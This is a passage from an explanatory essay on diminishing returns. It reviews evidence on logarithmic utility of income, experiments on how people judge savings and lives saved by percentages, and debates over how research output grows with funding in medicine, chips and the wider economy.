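| 0.5 (square root) | 8.3 | 85,100 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 70 | 14,400 |
| 1.26 | 211 | 5,700 |
| 1.61 | 946 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 400 |

These figures assume that η is the same from $1,000 to $100,000, but there is little evidence for that at the lowest incomes. An article from the research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) proposes that analysts give a dollar a weight of at most 5 for the poorest households and at least 0.2 for the richest. Households reach those limits at incomes of about $14,000 and $140,000 a year, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size. About 85 percent of American households fall within that range, and academics know little about marginal utility outside it. An income of $1,000 is far below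 $14,000, so the figure of 946 could be badly wrong even if an η of 1.61 is right for most Americans.

The estimates also depend on what researchers count as the starting amount. Meyer and Meyer show that two definitions of the outcome must give different measures of relative risk aversion unless they are proportional to each other. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility over total wealth of $100,000, of which $20,000 is savings. Their relative risk aversion is 1 when measured against total wealth but only 0.2 when measured against savings. Researchers therefore can't combine Bernoulli's wide definition of wealth with an estimate of η based on a narrow one.

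### Objections to logarithmic utility

Hammitt objects to every attempt to infer the marginal value of income from people's choices. Suppose someone always picks the gamble with the highest average of ln x. An extra dollar may add less to their wellbeing when they are rich, or every dollar may add the same wellbeing and they may dislike risk. In the second case, they could rank each gamble by the certain sum they would exchange for it, and they would make the same choices. Hammitt makes a similar argument about saving, since people may prefer steady spending for its own sake.

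The philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler reply by adding the Bernoulli axiom, the assumption that people are neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself. Someone who turns down a fair bet in dollars must then expect a loss to reduce their wellbeing more than a win would raise it. The assumption makes the inference valid, but a person could reasonably be cautious about wellbeing as well as money, and we can't tell from their choices between gambles whether they are.

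Estimates from happiness surveys don't rely on that axiom, but they do assume that the step from 4 to 5 means as much as the step from 8 to 9, and that each step means the same for everyone. Adjusting for uneven use of the scale lowered the estimate of 1.26 only to 1.24. The meta-analysis also found no statistically significant differences between methods. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because surveys and behaviour require different assumptions, but it does not show that one person's unit of happiness equals another's.

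Another objection is that money eventually stops helping, whereas the logarithm rises forever. *Does Money and Economic Growth Buy Happiness*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the best-known evidence on both sides. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found no further gain in happiness above an income of $75,000. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such threshold in more than a million reports from 33,000 American adults, who recorded how they felt when their phones prompted them at random moments.

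Kahneman and Killingsworth later worked together to reconcile their results. *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (2025) explains that their joint analysis allowed the effect of income to differ between people and to change abruptly at certain incomes. A single smooth curve may therefore describe many individuals badly even if it describes the average person well.

Utility can also have an upper limit even if it always rises with income. When η is above 1, the exponent 1 − η is negative and utility can be written as −x^(1−η), which rises towards zero as income x grows but never reaches it. With η = 1.61, doubling any income adds about 34 percent of all the utility that further money could add.

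Another problem with summing raises over a population is that people may judge their income against what others earn. In international data, higher national income goes with greater happiness in poor countries, but in rich countries it has no significant effect of its own once researchers allow for factors such as health and social support. If comparison with others is the reason, a one percent raise for everyone in a rich country adds less happiness than the sum of what each raise would add alone. The million raises would then be worth fewer than 14,400 doubled incomes in a poor country.

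Because the logarithm has no lower limit, it also has the odd implication that no prize could justify even a tiny risk of losing everything. Bernoulli accepted this and wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton". The conclusion is less odd under his definition of wealth, by which a person who can still work or beg has not lost everything.

The logarithm rises without limit as wealth grows. Bernoulli used it to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game. He calculated that the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns 100 and about six to someone who owns 1,000. But if the prizes grow fast enough, for example to e^(2^n) ducats when the game ends on toss n, even the expected logarithm is infinite.

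The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had proposed two other solutions in a letter of 1728. In the first, money beyond 2^24 ducats (about 17 million) adds no value, and the original game is worth 13 ducats. In the second, value is the square root of the prize, and the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. All three functions explain why people would pay so little, so the puzzle is evidence for diminishing returns but not for the logarithm in particular.

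Bernoulli himself raised the problem of thresholds. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom will value that sum more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli replied that such cases are exceedingly rare and that a theory should describe what usually happens. His reply is fair for a rule about large populations, where a few prisoners hardly affect the average, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide about one prisoner.

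## Experiments on judging savings by percentages

When returns diminish, an extra dollar does more for a person who has little, so the starting amount matters. But people also judge savings by percentages when the starting amount doesn't affect what they gain.

The best-known example is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, where Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator. The salesman mentions that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, sells the same calculator for $5 less. For one group of 93 students, the jacket cost $125 and the calculator $15. For another group of 88, the prices were reversed. In the group with the $15 calculator, 68 percent said they would make the trip, compared with 29 percent in the group with the $125 calculator.

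Both groups would spend $140 without the trip and $135 with it, a saving of 3.6 percent. Shoppers end up with the same goods and the same wealth in both versions, so the diminishing value of money can't explain the gap. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people compare the $5 with the price of the calculator and leave out the jacket. In their prospect theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each further dollar matters less the further it is from that point. Paying $10 instead of $15 therefore feels like a bigger improvement than paying $120 instead of $125. If the feeling followed the logarithm of the price, the first saving would feel about ten times as big as the second.

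The students did not have to drive anywhere, so Tversky and Kahneman also cite evidence from real prices. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on any product, the prices of cheap and expensive products should vary between stores by about the same number of dollars. Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser found instead that when one product cost twice as much as another on average, the standard deviation of its prices was 1.86 times as large. On the scale Brauen and colleagues use, where λ = 0 means comparing by amount and λ = 1 means comparing by percentage, this is a λ of about 0.9. The evidence is indirect, since stores that sell expensive products may also differ more in their costs and service.

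*Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, by Li and Feldman, retested the calculator problem and 16 others about mental accounting, people's habit of sorting money into separate budgets in their heads. About 500 of the 1,007 Americans recruited online answered each problem. The results supported the original findings for 11 problems, gave mixed support for 3 and did not support 3. Reviewers at Peer Community in Registered Reports had approved the plan before any data existed, which made it hard to fit the hypotheses to the results. The study is good evidence for mental accounting in general, but it does not establish that the gap in the calculator problem is as wide as 68 to 29 percent.

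### The same number of lives in a small camp and a large one

The psychologist Ernst Weber found in the 1830s that people notice a change in a physical stimulus, such as a light, only if the change is a large enough percentage of the starting level. Gustav Fechner later proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, the same function that Bernoulli used for wealth. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested whether people judge the saving of lives in a similar way, a pattern they called psychophysical numbing.

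In the first experiment, 54 undergraduates played officials of a small developing country and compared programs that cost about the same. Two of the programs would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee program with a transport program and a jobs program, but not with the other refugee program. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers favoured the refugee program, ratings averaged 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When the researchers then asked the students directly about the two camps, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 14 percent chose the large one and 42 percent had no preference.

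Some of these students might have had good reasons, such as a higher risk of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp with too little water. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and some of those seven gave it as a reason to help the larger camp.

The second experiment made it clearer that the number of lives saved did not depend on the size of the camp. The researchers told 162 students that a water-purification plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any of several camps. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send the plane 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent when it was large. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who wrongly thought that the plane would save many more lives in small camps.

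In some scenarios, the plane had only a 60 percent chance of working, so it would save 900 lives a day on average instead of 1,500. The lower chance reduced the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which had no effect on the number of lives saved, changed the ratings more than five times as much as this 40 percent cut in the expected number of lives saved.

The students also gave slightly higher ratings when a camp already had much of its water. In small camps, the plane raised the share of the need met from either 5 to 50 percent or 50 to 95 percent. The first change increases the water supply by 900 percent and the second by 90 percent, so weighting by percentage growth in supply favours the first. But the first reduces the unmet need by 47 percent and the second by 90 percent, and the ratings fit these percentages better. People who judge by percentages can therefore reach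 opposite conclusions depending on whether they start from the supply or the unmet need.

In the third experiment, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment for each of three diseases would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65 percent of the students required more lives for the diseases that killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Their requirements correspond to a λ of about 0.8, so these students were closer to comparing by percentage than by amount. Another 28 percent required the same number for every disease, with a median of 100 lives.

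The same students then ranked three treatments, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. This time more than 60 percent ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16 percent by the proportion. Many people who use percentages when they judge one program at a time apparently stop when they see the numbers side by side.

### Which of these results held up

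Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate both refugee-camp experiments. Three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite pattern, with people more sensitive to lives saved when more people were at risk. FORRT, which runs an online atlas of replications, classifies the overall outcome as mixed. The original result, from 54 students, is therefore weak evidence that people prefer to save a larger proportion.

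A study with real money provides some evidence that people favor projects that prevent a larger proportion of deaths. *Quantitative biases (the 'distorted altruist')*, a review of research on charitable giving, describes how Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015) showed about 430 people an advertisement for a polio vaccination project that would prevent about 500 deaths a year. One version compared this with 60,000 deaths in Africa, of which the project would prevent 0.83 percent. The other compared it with about 500 deaths in Botswana, nearly all of which the project would prevent. Participants then divided 10 Swedish kronor (about $1.50) among three charities. Those who read about Botswana gave the project 4.30 kronor on average, and those who read about Africa gave it 3.50. The larger proportion therefore affected how people divided a gift, but the Botswana group did not say they would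 donate more than the Africa group if asked.

A preference for larger proportions may also help explain why people often do more for one known victim than for an unknown person in a large group. The known victim is treated as a group of one, so a rescue saves 100 percent of the group. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) concluded from two studies that this high proportion was the most important cause of the difference. The difference is small, however. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05 between having an identified victim and people's willingness to help.

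### Confusing a share with a number

People may weigh percentages because they confuse them with amounts. Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, asked students how much they would pay for government health insurance to cover treatments for various diseases. A treatment would save 90 or 900 people, and the disease killed 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people a year. Students would pay less to save the same number of people when more people were left without a cure. However, a treatment that saves only 90 of 10,000 patients may sound as if it barely works, so some students may have doubted that it would save even those 90.

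In a second experiment, Baron asked students how much they would pay to reduce deaths from various causes by 5 percent, and how much to save 2,600 people from each cause. Both options save the same number of people if a cause kills 52,000 a year, but if it kills 520,000, a 5 percent reduction saves 26,000. The students knew that some causes were more common than others, but their answers did not depend on whether the question gave a percentage or a number. Baron suggests that people tend to confuse proportions with differences, and he compares this to other confusions about quantities among children, adults and the news media.

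Another explanation is that the students ignored quantities altogether and paid according to how important each cause seemed. Baron's review from the same year, *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, gives several examples of this. In one study, people would pay only 20 percent more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. In another, people would pay only 57 percent more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one.

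If the answers about car safety reflected a power function, its exponent would be about 0.17, so preventing twice as many injuries would be worth only 12 percent more. Anyone who thought about the people injured would probably reject this. Answers to such questions are therefore poor evidence of how quickly the value of additional resources diminishes.

### The ratio-difference principle

According to the ratio-difference principle, a fixed difference between two amounts makes a bigger impression when the ratio between them is larger. In *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, Quattrone and Tversky (1988) studied how people choose between political candidates and vote on referendum issues. They found that changing the reference point could reverse people's preferences.

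Suppose a policy reduces unemployment from 10 to 5 percent. It halves unemployment but raises employment by only about one-eighteenth, from 90 to 95 percent. The principle therefore predicts that voters will support the policy more when they see the unemployment rates than when they see the employment rates, although the same people get jobs either way. It also predicts the result of the calculator problem, where the ratio of the old price to the new one is 1.5 for the cheap calculator and 1.04 for the expensive one. Any λ above zero fits the principle, so the principle predicts the direction of people's mistakes but not their size.

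Measuring a benefit against a smaller group can also make the percentage look larger. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases.

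### Miles per gallon

In the calculator problem, people know that they would save $5 either way, but savings are harder to see when fuel efficiency is given in miles per gallon. In *The MPG Illusion*, Larrick and Soll (2008) pointed out that people misjudge fuel savings when they compare cars by miles per gallon. Drivers pay for gallons, and a car that travels m miles per gallon uses D/m gallons over D miles. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons (from 1,000 to 500), while going from 25 to 50 saves 200 (from 400 to 200).

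| Change in miles per gallon | Gain in miles per gallon | Percentage gain | Gallons saved over 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 1 | 10% | 91 |
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 100% | 500 |
| 25 to 50 | 25 | 100% | 200 |
| 50 to 100 | 50 | 100% | 100 |

Neither the amount nor the percentage gained in miles per gallon reliably shows how much fuel is saved. Going from 25 to 50 miles per gallon is a larger increase than going from 10 to 20, and the same percentage increase, but it saves less than half as much fuel over the same distance. Improving a car that gets 10 miles per gallon by 10 percent saves nearly as much fuel as doubling the efficiency of a car that gets 50.

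This error comes from the unit of measurement. Every gallon costs the same, so the value of saving fuel is linear in gallons. But the fuel bill for a given distance is proportional to 1/m, where m is miles per gallon, so each extra mile per gallon saves less than the one before. The savings follow the same curve as the utility function with η = 2, and diminish faster than they would under a logarithmic function. If carmakers listed gallons per 10,000 miles, buyers could find the fuel saved by subtracting one figure from the other.

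The comparison also assumes that both cars travel the same distance. If the car that goes from 25 to 50 miles per gallon travels 25,000 miles while the other travels 10,000, each change saves 500 gallons. A taxi company might therefore be right to upgrade its more efficient cars first if it drives them much further.

A change of unit can also affect how people judge deaths. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's impressions of the death tolls of wars followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so eight times as many deaths seemed like only about twice as many. When people saw the same totals expressed as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so their impressions were almost proportional to the number of deaths.

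### Where the starting amount does matter

In the calculator and refugee-camp problems, the researchers fixed the gain at $5 and a certain number of lives, respectively. The answers show that a percentage can feel important when it is not, but not that percentages are irrelevant when the same dollars achieve less as the total grows. For example, someone who thinks $1,000 helps a poor person more than a rich one is not making the same mistake as people who focused on the percentage in the calculator problem.

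The same distinction applies to the AI budgets. Someone who prefers raising safety research from $1 million to $10 million over a 1 percent cut in general AI research may have good evidence of diminishing returns, or may just be impressed by the 900 percent increase. Describing the choice without percentages can help show which. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the choice is between 45 more safety researchers and 500 fewer general AI researchers. If the preference disappears, it probably depended on the percentage. Someone who still prefers the increase should be able to explain what the 45 researchers would achieve that makes up for the difference in numbers.

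The number of people at risk can matter for saving lives too. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think the value of saving a given number of people usually should not depend on how many others remain at risk. But curing the last 1,500 cases of an infectious disease may end an outbreak and prevent thousands of later cases, while curing 1,500 out of 75,000 may not. Then the higher proportion is a sign that the program will save more lives in the end.

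### Percentages when the totals are unknown

A defender of percentages can call them a reasonable rule of thumb because people often don't know the totals. Suppose a news report mentions one program that cuts deaths from one disease by 20 percent and another that cuts deaths from a second disease by 5 percent. If the percentages give no clue to how many people each disease kills, the expected number of lives each program saves is its percentage multiplied by the expected number of deaths. Someone with no idea which disease kills more people should therefore choose the 20 percent cut. If they then learn that the first disease kills 10,000 people a year and the second kills 100,000, they should switch, because the first program would save 2,000 lives a year and the second would save 5,000.

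The rule also works for regular spending. If a household spends $3,000 a year on groceries and $3,000 on clothes, a one-third discount on either saves $1,000, while a 4 percent discount saves $120. A shopper who has learned to look for large percentage discounts might apply the same habit when buying a single calculator, where it no longer helps.

Saving a higher percentage of people can also mean a lower cost per life saved. Suppose that saving 4,500 people requires treating everyone in a camp, at $100 per person treated. The treatment costs $1.1 million in the camp of 11,000, or about $244 per life saved, and $25 million in the camp of 250,000, or about $5,556 per life saved. In the refugee experiments, however, the cost did not depend on the size of the camp, so the percentage did not indicate the cost per life saved.

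An article from the British Academy explains how people could become insensitive to large death tolls without deliberately following a rule. People judge an event by comparing it with others they have come across, and most deadly events kill few people. An increase from 10 deaths to 20 therefore moves an event past many others they remember, while an increase from 10,010 to 10,020 moves it past hardly any. This explanation predicts that people in countries with frequent large disasters will be more sensitive to differences between large death tolls. It may explain why people become insensitive, but the value of saving ten people from a disaster doesn't depend on how often disasters happen.

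Tversky and Kahneman accept that it can be sensible to use the most readily available description of a problem when looking for others takes effort. That is a good reason to use percentages when the totals are hard to find, but a weak one in the calculator problem, where calculating the saving takes one subtraction.

People may also choose percentages to suit a conclusion they have already reached. *Quantitative biases* raises the possibility that people who don't want to donate describe a problem as too large to solve to make helping seem futile. A person who rejects famine relief because it would save only 2 percent of the victims, but supports a road safety law that would prevent 2 percent of traffic deaths, is not following a consistent rule of thumb.

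## How research output grows with funding: medicine and computer chips

Diminishing returns justify favouring a small research budget over a large one only if returns diminish fast enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposes a specific rate. In a field with many unlike problems, he argues, progress tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, so every doubling of the total adds the same amount of progress. He calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.)

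### One problem of unknown difficulty

The argument starts with a single problem that needs solving only once, such as how to build an economical fusion reactor. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problem has a fixed difficulty, a spending threshold like the one for the vaccine trial, but that nobody knows what the threshold is. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well.

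People may not know the cost of developing fusion even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt describes this as having no amount X for which they are more than 30 percent sure that the cost lies between X and 10X. He suggests a simple approximation that treats the cost as equally likely to fall within any tenfold range between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x).

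For example, suppose a problem takes somewhere between $1 million and $10 billion to solve. That span contains four tenfold ranges, so each has a 25 percent chance of containing the amount needed. Raising funding from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $9 billion and adds the same 25 points. An extra $1 million adds about 1 percentage point when funding is already $10 million and about 0.01 points when it is $1 billion.

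Those figures apply before anyone starts work. If researchers have already spent $1 billion without success, they know the difficulty is above $1 billion, which makes each remaining possibility more likely. The next $1 million then has a 0.043 percent chance of solving the problem, four times the earlier figure. If they have spent only $10 million on a similar problem without success, the next $1 million has a 1.4 percent chance of solving it. The next $1 million is still more likely to solve the less-funded problem, but by a factor of about 32 instead of 95.

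The approximation depends on ignorance of the problem, so any knowledge of the problem's structure can make it wrong. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but $2 million was plainly no more likely than $1 million to produce and deliver doses for billions of people. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part of known cost. The project cannot be completed for less than the cost of the routine part. People may also know a slow but certain method, which limits how difficult the problem can be and makes success much more likely once there is enough money to use it.

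### A field of many problems

For a single problem, only the expected returns are logarithmic, because the funder gets everything or nothing. Cotton-Barratt expects the actual returns across a whole field to be roughly logarithmic too. He assumes that the difficulties of the problems range fairly smoothly over several powers of ten, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

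Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that solving each group yields about the same benefit. The first group costs $10 million in total, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. If researchers start with the cheapest problems, each roughly tenfold increase in total spending adds about the same amount of progress.

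Researchers don't always know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt compares two extremes. If researchers know everything, they start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar, and returns are again roughly logarithmic over a middle range, as long as benefits vary less widely than costs. If they know nothing, they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems. He tests this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 if returns were logarithmic. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

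The gap arises because problems are running out, so the remaining researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens in most real fields, where research tends to raise new questions. The classification of finite simple groups, a long mathematical project with a definite end, may be an exception.

The assumption about difficulties matters more than the order of work. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects logarithmic returns to an inverse-square distribution of cost-effectiveness. With that distribution, a funder who accepts projects half as cost-effective as before can spend twice as much in total. If halving the standard let the funder spend four times as much, returns would follow the square root of spending. Funders could in principle check which pattern holds by listing the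 projects they turned down, but the post's author does not know which distributions are realistic.

### Exponential funding and linear progress

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law from observation in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He saw that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic. If resources at time t are R·e^(gt), where g is their growth rate, then a logarithmic function gives total progress of a·ln R + a·g·t, where a is a constant. The second term grows by the same amount every year, so total progress rises in a straight line. Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments, an explanation that would apply only to some fields. Cotton-Barratt derived his law before he knew of Rescher's work, so Rescher's observations were an independent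 test of the theory.

Cotton-Barratt uses the law to estimate the health gains from increasing medical research resources. Suppose those resources grow by 3 percent a year and the research adds about 6 months of healthy life expectancy per decade, or 0.6 months a year. A 3 percent increase in total resources then adds 0.6 months, so a = 0.6/ln 1.03, or about 20.3 months. Doubling the resources adds 20.3 × ln 2, or about 14 months. As a check, resources growing by 3 percent a year double in about 23 years, and 23 years at 0.6 months a year also gives about 14 months.

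In a model where each problem has a fixed difficulty, "total resources" means everything ever invested. After a long period of 3 percent growth, one year's budget is about 3 percent of that total, so doubling that budget adds about 0.6 months rather than 14.

Even that gain shrinks with time, because later researchers would have made some of the same discoveries anyway. When total spending to date has doubled, the extra money is only about 1.5 percent of it, and healthy life expectancy is about 0.3 months higher than it would have been without that money. Cotton-Barratt considers this comparison essential for judging the value of research. The average value of past research would be the right measure only if nobody could do the work later.

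Drug approvals also fit the law. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate, although the resources for finding them have grown exponentially. But Cotton-Barratt notes that this may have causes other than the exhaustion of easy discoveries. If regulators had started to demand larger trials, for instance, each approval would have cost more even if good drugs were as easy to find as ever.

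Chips seem to behave very differently, because their performance has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt explains this with the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage whenever production doubles. He assumes that the effort spent on learning is proportional to production and that the effects of breakthroughs multiply. If every doubling of production leads to two breakthroughs that each cut costs by 10 percent, costs fall by 19 percent per doubling. When production grows exponentially, breakthroughs come at a steady rate and costs fall exponentially over time.

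The same steady flow of breakthroughs could produce a straight line for drugs and an exponential curve for chips, because a new drug adds one to the total, while a chip breakthrough multiplies what engineers have already achieved.

### Young fields and old ones

Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher than it predicts, and at the end, where they may be lower. In his example, each problem costs 5 percent more than the last, so the tenth costs only 1.55 times as much as the first, and early returns are close to linear. Once researchers have solved the last problem, further money achieves nothing.

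Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compares the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with its square root in young ones. A young field that grows from 100 contributors to 400 would double its first-rate contributors. He is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, and a field may also attract different kinds of people as it matures.

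If Wagner-Döbler's pattern is general, assuming logarithmic returns overstates how quickly returns diminish in a young field such as AI safety. This could matter a lot for the forum's two AI budgets, because switching both from logarithmic to square-root returns lowered the break-even weight from 229 to 4.3.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence on chips comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the amount each researcher adds to that rate. They estimate the number of researchers from research and development spending, adjusted for wages.

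The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen by about 6.5 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Agriculture shows a similar decline. Chicago Booth's *Economy-boosting ideas are increasingly hard to find* reports that the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to keep yields rising at the same pace.

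The factor of 18 counts all research at the main chip companies, including some that has little to do with semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues also calculate the increase without that work and get a factor of 8.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) show how further assumptions could remove the increase altogether. If half of today's semiconductor research is about products such as solar cells and sensors, the factor of 8 falls to 4. If the most talented engineers have also moved to software, and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, it falls further to 1. They present this as a robustness test and find it implausible that the number of researchers stayed constant. The exact size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but it is fairly certain that there was one.

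### Percentages or transistors

A more basic objection is that research productivity appears to have fallen only because Bloom and colleagues measured output in percentages. Guzey and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for wheat. The same number of researchers raises yields by 3 percent a year in 1970 and 2 percent in 2010, so each researcher's productivity falls by a third when measured in percentages. But yields are much higher by 2010, so the annual gain has risen from 3 bushels per acre to 5.4, and each researcher is 80 percent more productive when output is measured in bushels.

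For chips, the two measures differ enormously. Chips gained 1,155,546 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as they had in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose 64,197-fold. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, made a similar point about an earlier draft, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling had. He added that exponential models are not the natural baseline just because they are easy to write down.

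A simple model lets us apply both measures to the same research. Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the chip study, proposed in 1995 that steady exponential growth requires an ever larger research effort. In one version of this model, the growth rate of A, the number of transistors on a chip, equals c·R·A^(−β), where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β shows how quickly progress gets harder. If A grows by 35 percent a year while R grows by about 6.7 percent, β must be 6.7/35, or about 0.19.

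In the model, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,200-fold by 2014, compared with about 3-million-fold if it had doubled every two years. The growth rate would have fallen from 35 to 9 percent a year, but each researcher would have been adding about 300 times as many transistors a year as in 1971.

| Case | Change in output per researcher, in percentage growth | Change in output per researcher, in amounts |
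|---|---|---|
| Wheat, invented figures, 1970 to 2010 | Falls by a third | Rises by 80 percent |
| Chips, 1971 to 2014 | Falls 18-fold | Rises 64,197-fold |
| Chips with a constant number of researchers, in the model | Falls about 4-fold | Rises about 300-fold |

A funder needs to know the value of the extra transistors, which neither the percentage increase nor the number added measures. Doubling a computer's transistors from a thousand to two thousand may add about as much usefulness as doubling them from one million to two million. If so, value grows with the logarithm of the number of transistors, and the percentage increase is the right measure. For someone who simulates the weather and can use every extra transistor equally well, the right measure is the number added.

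The difference is large because transistor numbers grew much faster than research effort. If research caused the whole increase, the number of transistors rose roughly with the fifth power of research effort, since 18 to the fifth power is about 2 million. Someone who values every transistor equally would conclude that returns to chip research increase steeply. If value is instead logarithmic in the number of transistors, each doubling of research effort, R, adds the same value, because ln(R^5) = 5·ln R. The same history can therefore support either increasing returns or Cotton-Barratt's law, depending on how transistors are valued.

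### Why medicine uses years instead of percentages

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues switch from measuring output as percentage growth to counting years of life saved, because life expectancy normally rises in a straight line. On this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease.

Guzey and colleagues object that choosing whichever measure has grown steadily makes output constant by construction, so research productivity must fall in proportion to the rise in the number of researchers, however fast progress has been. They add that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent, measuring crop yields in percentages even though yields also rose in a straight line. Because the risk of death climbs so steeply with age, each extra year of life may require more ideas than the one before. If so, the productivity of medical researchers rose by a factor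 of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit, and that they had studied exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argued that if a field needs exponentially more research just to grow linearly, then exponential growth in that field is certainly getting harder. With this reply they defended their claim about exponential growth, but conceded that "ideas" in their title has a more technical meaning than most readers would suppose.

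For a health funder, years of life are a better measure than percentages, because a year added to a life expectancy of 80 is worth about as much to the person who lives it as a year added to a life expectancy of 50. The switch that Guzey and colleagues criticise as inconsistent therefore makes the medical figures reflect value more closely.

Those figures also allow a rough check on Cotton-Barratt's 14 months. According to Chicago Booth, life expectancy has risen by about two years per decade since 1950, while the number of health researchers grew almost 16-fold. The number of researchers therefore doubled about every 13.5 years, and each doubling went with about 2.7 extra years of life. This is more than twice Cotton-Barratt's figure, but it credits research with the whole rise in life expectancy, including anything due to higher incomes or less smoking, and it counts all years of life instead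 of only healthy ones. Knowing that returns are logarithmic isn't enough to work out the value of a doubling, so a funder also has to decide how much of the progress to attribute to research.

### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

The same dispute exists about the whole economy. Economists measure its technological progress by total factor productivity, the output that a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Textbook models assume that productivity grows by a constant percentage each year, but Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45 percent at first, but only about 1.2 percent by the late 1980s, because productivity had doubled.

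Philippon tests the two models by how well they forecast. Both fit the American data from 1947 to 1983 about equally well. When he extends them to 2019, the additive model is much more accurate, while the exponential model predicts too much growth. In data on 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. What economists call a productivity slowdown may therefore be the normal result of adding equal amounts to a growing total.

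The yearly amounts change occasionally. In a revised version, Philippon (2023) finds that they increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The path is therefore nearly straight between these breaks, but over several centuries it curves upwards like an exponential. The additive model is a good guide to the next ten or twenty years, but it can't predict when the next break will come.

Additive growth doesn't remove the evidence of diminishing returns to research. Philippon warns that it does not necessarily solve the puzzle of falling research productivity (quoted in a 2022 post by the blogger himaginary, also called *Additive Growth*). When the number of researchers keeps growing, standard models predict that productivity will rise by larger amounts each year, so if the amounts stay the same, each researcher is adding less.

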